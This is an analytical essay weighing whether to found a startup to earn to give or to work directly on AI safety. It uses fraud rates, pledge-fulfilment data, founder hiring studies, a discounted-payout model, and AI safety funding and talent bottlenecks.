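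The post makes a better criticism of *Be more ambitious*, an 80,000 Hours article that used Bankman-Fried as a case study. The article told readers to limit their downsides, but its advice on backup plans covered only their own savings, health and career. It left out customers, employees, and charities that might come to depend on the promised money. Wiblin's hypothetical gamble has the same gap, because its worst result is a donation of zero. He later wrote that a donor who risks an existing foundation's money can do far worse than zero, since people have built organisations and careers around its funding.

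The collapse removes the main evidence for the 2021 post, because the fortune behind its argument came from a company that was misusing deposits. It does not refute risk-neutral giving, since a founder can risk her own prospects without using anyone else's money, and a venture with a 20% chance of success usually fails.

The $10 billion bet was doubtful even without the fraud. Someone who takes it ten times in a row, staking everything each time, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up with about $10 trillion and otherwise loses everything. The average outcome is still $10 billion. But to be indifferent between keeping $10 billion and making those ten bets, a donor must believe that the last trillion would do as much good per dollar as the first billion, and no cause in this debate is anywhere near that large.

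### What 80,000 Hours advises now

80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* still lists tech startups among the highest-earning options, but the organisation is "unsure" how much to recommend trying to become extremely rich, and says the answer probably depends on the person. Its main worry is that a founder with a fortune to protect may be tempted to act unethically, even if she started with good intentions. It considers this a minor concern for engineers or doctors who donate part of their salary. It also points out that politicians and leaders of large organisations face the same temptation, and that the world might not be better if all altruists avoided powerful positions.

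80,000 Hours advises against taking a harmful job in order to donate, even if the good done by the donations seems to outweigh the harm. It recommends that ambitious people make a public pledge, have friends who also give, and find advisers who are willing to confront them. It also recommends formal corporate governance and a plan made in advance for distributing the money, ideally with other people making some of the decisions.

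Governance may be the hardest of these to get. *Venture Fraud* (2026), a study of venture-backed companies, notes that founders have kept more control since the mid-2000s and face less pressure from investors, which could leave more room for fraud. A founder who wants outside checks may therefore have to ask for them.

Publicly known fraud is rare among startups as a whole. In *YCombinator fraud rates*, West found that alleged fraud had closed three of 3,951 Y Combinator companies and seriously damaged two more, about 0.1% in total. Among companies worth $100 million or more, he puts the rate at 1–2%. The higher figure is more relevant to large donations, because most of the money comes from companies of that size. It includes unproven allegations and excludes undetected fraud.

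Founders can also do harm legally. Tomasik guesses that a computer-hardware startup is bad for the world on balance, because faster progress in computing leaves society less time to prepare for artificial general intelligence. This harm grows with the company's success, so founders who donate more may also do more harm.

### How much founders really donate

West's career is a useful test because he published his plans before he knew the result. He had pledged to give away everything he earned above the minimum wage. In 80,000 Hours' *Podcast with Ben West, who expects to donate tens of millions*, from December 2015, he said he expected to donate $10–20 million from his healthcare company, with at least a 50% chance that it would fail and leave him nothing to give.

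Another company later bought it. West cannot disclose the price, but he says he immediately put his donations into a *donor-advised fund*, an account that gives the donor a tax deduction right away and pays charities later. He can't take the money back, so in that sense he kept his commitment, but when he described this, he had distributed only about 20% of the money to charities.

Founders Pledge, a nonprofit whose members promise part of their future proceeds to charity, has figures for a much larger group. Its *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* reported that by April 2025 members had pledged more than $11.5 billion and donated over $1.5 billion, or about 13 cents for every dollar pledged. The donated total has since passed $2 billion, according to its *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of*. During 2025 members pledged another $1.5 billion and moved $359 million to charity, including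 $193 million to causes that Founders Pledge recommends as high-impact.

Because of this gap, one should discount pledged sums heavily, much like the paper valuations they come from. Members aren't necessarily breaking their word, since most can't pay before an exit.

Shulman compared his plan to the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, that the 57 original signers have given $201 billion. Those who are still billionaires would have to give another $370 billion to fulfil their pledges today. Fortune (2026) reports that about 80% of signers' donations went to private foundations and donor-advised funds, which can hold money for years. A spokesperson for the pledge has called the institute's report misleading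 because it excludes gifts to foundations.

The share a founder gives matters as much as whether she keeps her promise. If she makes $20 million and donates 10%, charity gets $2 million. By the end of 2022, Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who worked for years at Google, and his wife Julia Wise had given about the same amount by donating 30–50% of their income over 13 years.

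## Career capital and the comparison with direct AI safety work

Most founders never have a fortune to give away, so for them the value of trying depends mainly on how it affects the rest of their careers. Todd expected even a failed startup to look impressive. Two later studies reached opposite conclusions about this, largely because they covered very different founders.

### Founders looking for a job

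For *The Evaluation of Founder Failure and Success by Hiring Firms*, Botelho and Chang (2023) sent applications to 2,400 software engineering jobs in the US, randomly varying whether the applicant had never founded a company, had founded one that failed, or had founded one that succeeded. *Are Founders Discriminated Against If They Look For Jobs?*, a blog summary of the study, reports that the applicants were otherwise alike in skills, education and interests, and gives the exact callback rates.

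| Applicant | Callback rate | Applications per callback |
|---|---|---|
| Never founded a company | 24% | 4.2 |
| Founded one that failed | 16.2% | 6.2 |
| Founded one that succeeded | 10.9% | 9.2 |

Botelho and Chang conclude that recruiters worried mainly about fit and commitment, meaning whether a former founder would settle into an ordinary job and stay. If recruiters had simply doubted founders' ability, successful founders should have done better than failed ones. The penalty came mostly from older companies. At those more than ten years old, successful founders got a callback about 7% of the time, compared with 16% at younger ones. Results were similar for men and women.

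The jobs were entry-level, so recruiters might have thought the founders overqualified. Botelho and Chang checked this by sending another 400 applications for mid-level jobs, and founders again did worse. Waverly Ding and two colleagues found a similar preference for non-founders when they gave 275 experienced recruiters four equally strong résumés, two from founders and two from executives. The recruiters were 23–29% less likely to favour the founders, according to the Strategic Management Society.

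Some former founders describe the same difficulty. Fortune (2023) reports that a bakery owner who applied for a front-office job was told the company wasn't hiring bakers. Nistha Dube, who left entrepreneurship for education, told Fortune (2024) that she regularly had to explain the change to sceptical recruiters.

West is more optimistic. He thinks founders can impress employers without an exit if they can point to, say, $10 million in yearly revenue, 30 employees or a famous investor. Most founders don't get nearly that far. West admits that he is mostly speculating, because he knows few people who spent years on a plausible company that then failed.

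A failed startup looks like a modest setback for our programmer, who would then need about six applications per callback instead of four. We can't tell from the experiment whether she would get an offer, or at what salary.

### Founders who had raised venture capital

*Failing Just Fine* (Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and colleagues, 2023) followed 12,043 founders of venture-backed companies through their online résumés. It scored each job by its *seniority*, the median number of years people take to first reach that title at a company of that size in that industry. At the largest IT companies, a software engineer scores 5 and a lead software engineer 12.

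Researchers compared each founder with people who had left a similar college at about the same time, had been at the same level early in their careers, and held an equally senior job in the same industry just before the founder left to start a company. After their startups, the founders took jobs that were 2.7 to 4.2 years more senior than their peers' and paid an estimated 14–24% more. Founders of failed companies ended up about a year and a half less senior than successful founders, but still more senior than the peers who had never left.

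This is encouraging, since more than three-quarters of such startups fail. But every founder in the sample had already persuaded venture capitalists to invest, and investors may pick people who would have risen quickly anyway. Before starting their companies, the founders were already two to three years of seniority ahead of people who had begun at the same level. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues therefore call their results suggestive correlations. Their wage figures are also medians for each occupation, not the founders' actual earnings.

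The founders were also experienced. Their last jobs before founding scored about 15 on average, and common titles included vice president and chief technology officer. Carey's best guess is that 99 in 100 attempts end without raising money. A young programmer who never raises money has more in common with the applicants in Botelho and Chang's experiment, and for her, Todd's claim that founding is among the best ways to build career capital looks too strong.

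AI safety organisations may value founding experience more than an old software company does, because they are short of people who can build organisations. Neither study tested this. Founders of failed venture-backed companies spent an average of 4.6 years on them, which is a long time for someone who thinks AI risk is urgent.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks the paths

In April 2026, the career menu on the 80,000 Hours site began with nine AI-focused paths, including governance, technical safety research and grantmaking. Its "other top paths" included founding new organisations and earning to give.

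Todd (2023), in *Founder of new projects tackling top problems*, describes "founding new organisations" as finding a gap in the work on a pressing problem, working out a solution, and building an organisation that can ideally continue without its founder. A startup founded for its profits falls under earning to give instead, which 80,000 Hours does not think is usually the best way to make an impact.

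That statement supports the ranking implied by the site's labels, which place AI safety work above founding a startup, but the ranking is still an inference. The menu order is weak evidence, since it may only reflect how the site groups its topics.

80,000 Hours also suggests two ways for readers to make the comparison themselves. The first is to use earning to give as a baseline. Our programmer would estimate how much she could donate from the best-paid harmless job she would do well in, and how much good the best charities could do with the money, then look for direct work that does more good. The second is to ask the organisations she most admires whether they would rather employ her or receive, say, $30,000 a year. 80,000 Hours warns that people early in their careers will find it hard to judge how good they could become at direct work.

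Jeff Kaufman, a standard example of earning to give, left Google in 2022 to work on a project that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics. He and his wife now expect most of their impact to come from their work rather than their donations.

### Putting a price on the choice

A salaried donor can give this year, while a founder usually has to wait for an exit. At West's higher discount rate of 20% a year, the average venture-backed payout of $5.8 million is worth $1.9 million today if it arrives after five years, and $1.2 million after seven. This rate makes sense if each year of delay carries a one in five chance that the money comes too late to matter.

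Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 update from the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives two reasons for a high rate but quantifies neither. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. AI may also transform the world within the next few years.

The question 80,000 Hours suggests asking can supply the other half of the comparison. Suppose an AI safety organisation tells our programmer that a year of her work is worth as much to it as a donation of $100,000. If she founds a company instead, assume that she gives up after a year if she can't raise venture capital. If she can, she stays until the exit and donates the whole average payout. For an exit after five years, founding does equally good when

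*p* × $1.9 million = $100,000 × (1 + 2.36*p*)

where *p* is her chance of raising venture capital and 2.36 is the value of the four extra years away from direct work, discounted at 20%. This gives a *p* of 6%. The table shows the chance she would need in other cases.

| Value of a year of her work | Exit after 5 years | Exit after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| $100,000 | 6% | 11% |
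| $200,000 | 14% | 32% |
| $500,000 | 69% | Never worth it |

If she keeps half of the payout, she needs the chance of success listed for work worth twice as much. Carey's 1% is below the required chance in every row, including the first, which could equally describe an engineer who donates $30,000 a year from her salary.

The result changes for a founder who already has a place at Y Combinator. On the earlier estimates she can expect $9–24 million, which is worth $1.9–5.0 million today if she receives it after seven years. Direct work would beat that only if a year of it were worth at least $480,000 at the low estimate, or $1.3 million at the high one.

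### Whether AI safety needs money or people

An organisation's answer to our programmer depends on whether it needs money or people more. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. At that pace, it would commit $5.8 million about every two days. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

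Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund.

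Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) points out that the founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable. Its value also moves with the share price. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put its value at about $38 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But if 1% of the founders' pledge reached AI safety, that 1% would equal more than 190 average venture-backed payouts.

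Few people can direct this money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he says, the money usually sits in an account for another year. At a 20% discount rate, delaying $30 million by a year costs $6 million, slightly more than the average venture-backed founder makes in total.

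Readers challenged Muehlhauser, who was advertising jobs on his own team. One named five organisations he thought could make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that such groups may want a wider range of funders, fall below Coefficient Giving's standard for extra money, or be waiting for someone to review their case. Another reader complained that organisations urge people to apply, reject them, and then say they lack the funds to take every eligible applicant.

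These accounts are compatible because AI safety can be short of founders and grantmakers while its organisations turn away many applicants for junior posts. Muehlhauser says that generalist grantmaking roles often suit people straight out of university, so our programmer should apply before assuming that she has no chance. If several organisations reject her, the case for donating becomes much stronger.

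A founder who made her fortune outside AI could also fund groups that Anthropic money is unlikely to reach, because she would not have the same conflict of interest. According to Transformer, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, does not accept donations from AI companies or their executives, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, will probably receive little Anthropic money.

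### People who could do either

Anyone with unusually good odds as a founder probably has unusually good alternatives, as West noted about his own estimates. He found that the income of Y Combinator founders, discounted at 20%, came close to the higher figures he had heard for the value of direct work. But he expected a fairly strong correlation between being near the top as a founder and being near the top in direct work. High average earnings among founders are therefore weak evidence for choosing a startup over direct work, because the fair comparison is with an outstanding direct worker rather than an average one.

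The overlap is surely incomplete, since a person can be excellent at selling software and hiring engineers without any talent for alignment research. But she could contribute to AI safety without doing research. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Muehlhauser called for new organisations to test the most capable AI models independently, investigate accidents and check companies' safety claims. Many of these projects could attract substantial funding, but few people are willing to build them. Coefficient Giving has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund such founders.

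For someone with a founder's talents who cares most about AI risk, founding an AI safety organisation is a stronger alternative to a startup than a research job is. She would use the same skills, start working on the problem in the first year, and not need an exit, though her organisation might still achieve nothing.

One clear advantage of earning to give is that donors can easily switch causes. A founder who sells her company in 2033 can fund whatever looks most important then, while someone who has spent seven years on one approach may find it hard to switch. Partly for this reason, 80,000 Hours recommends earning to give to people who are very unsure which problems are most pressing. This flexibility matters less to someone who thinks the next few years will be decisive.

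### Startups that make AI safer or speed it up

A founder can also do good before an exit if the company's product reduces AI risk. Amodo Design, a British hardware company that 80,000 Hours featured in 2026, builds prototype tools for checking how data centres use their AI chips. If the US and China agreed to pause training new models, each would want proof that the other was complying. Amodo's pilot reruns a data centre's work on a separate server and checks whether the agreed model accounts for all the network traffic. If it does, the chips are serving an existing model rather than training a new one.

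Amodo's chief executive, Tom Milton, estimates that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on this kind of verification. A startup that brought in ten more would enlarge the field by a fifth. Customers would be hard to find, because the biggest buyers would presumably be the parties to a deal that does not exist yet. A founder may therefore need investors who accept a low return in exchange for the social benefit. Muehlhauser writes that AI safety funders plan to make investments as well as grants. Software founders can also apply to Surplus, a new incubator run by Austin Chen for AI safety and effective altruist projects.

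West warns that making money while having an impact is harder than just making money. He thinks companies that manage both tend to need a lot of capital up front and to sell something that does great good simply by existing. He is wary of plans to build a profitable product first and a beneficial one later, because they have a poor track record.

Other startups may speed up AI itself. According to 80,000 Hours, Wiblin told staff at AI companies in 2026 that helping to make models more capable looked worse than before, especially if it brings forward the point at which AI systems can build their own successors. His reasoning applies even more strongly to a founder, who chooses what her company makes. A firm that sells tools for automating AI research contributes directly to what Wiblin fears, while one that uses existing models to process dental bills does little to speed up AI beyond providing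 some revenue to the models' developer. Since most new Y Combinator companies work on AI, many founders will have to decide where their product falls between these two.

Anthropic is the hardest case because its founders have promised more money than anyone else in this debate, and they made it by building some of the most capable AI models in the world. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. Under 80,000 Hours' rule against doing harm in order to donate, giving away the promised $112 billion would not justify that acceleration if it is harmful. Anthropic's defenders would have to argue that its work does more to make AI safe than to speed up its development.
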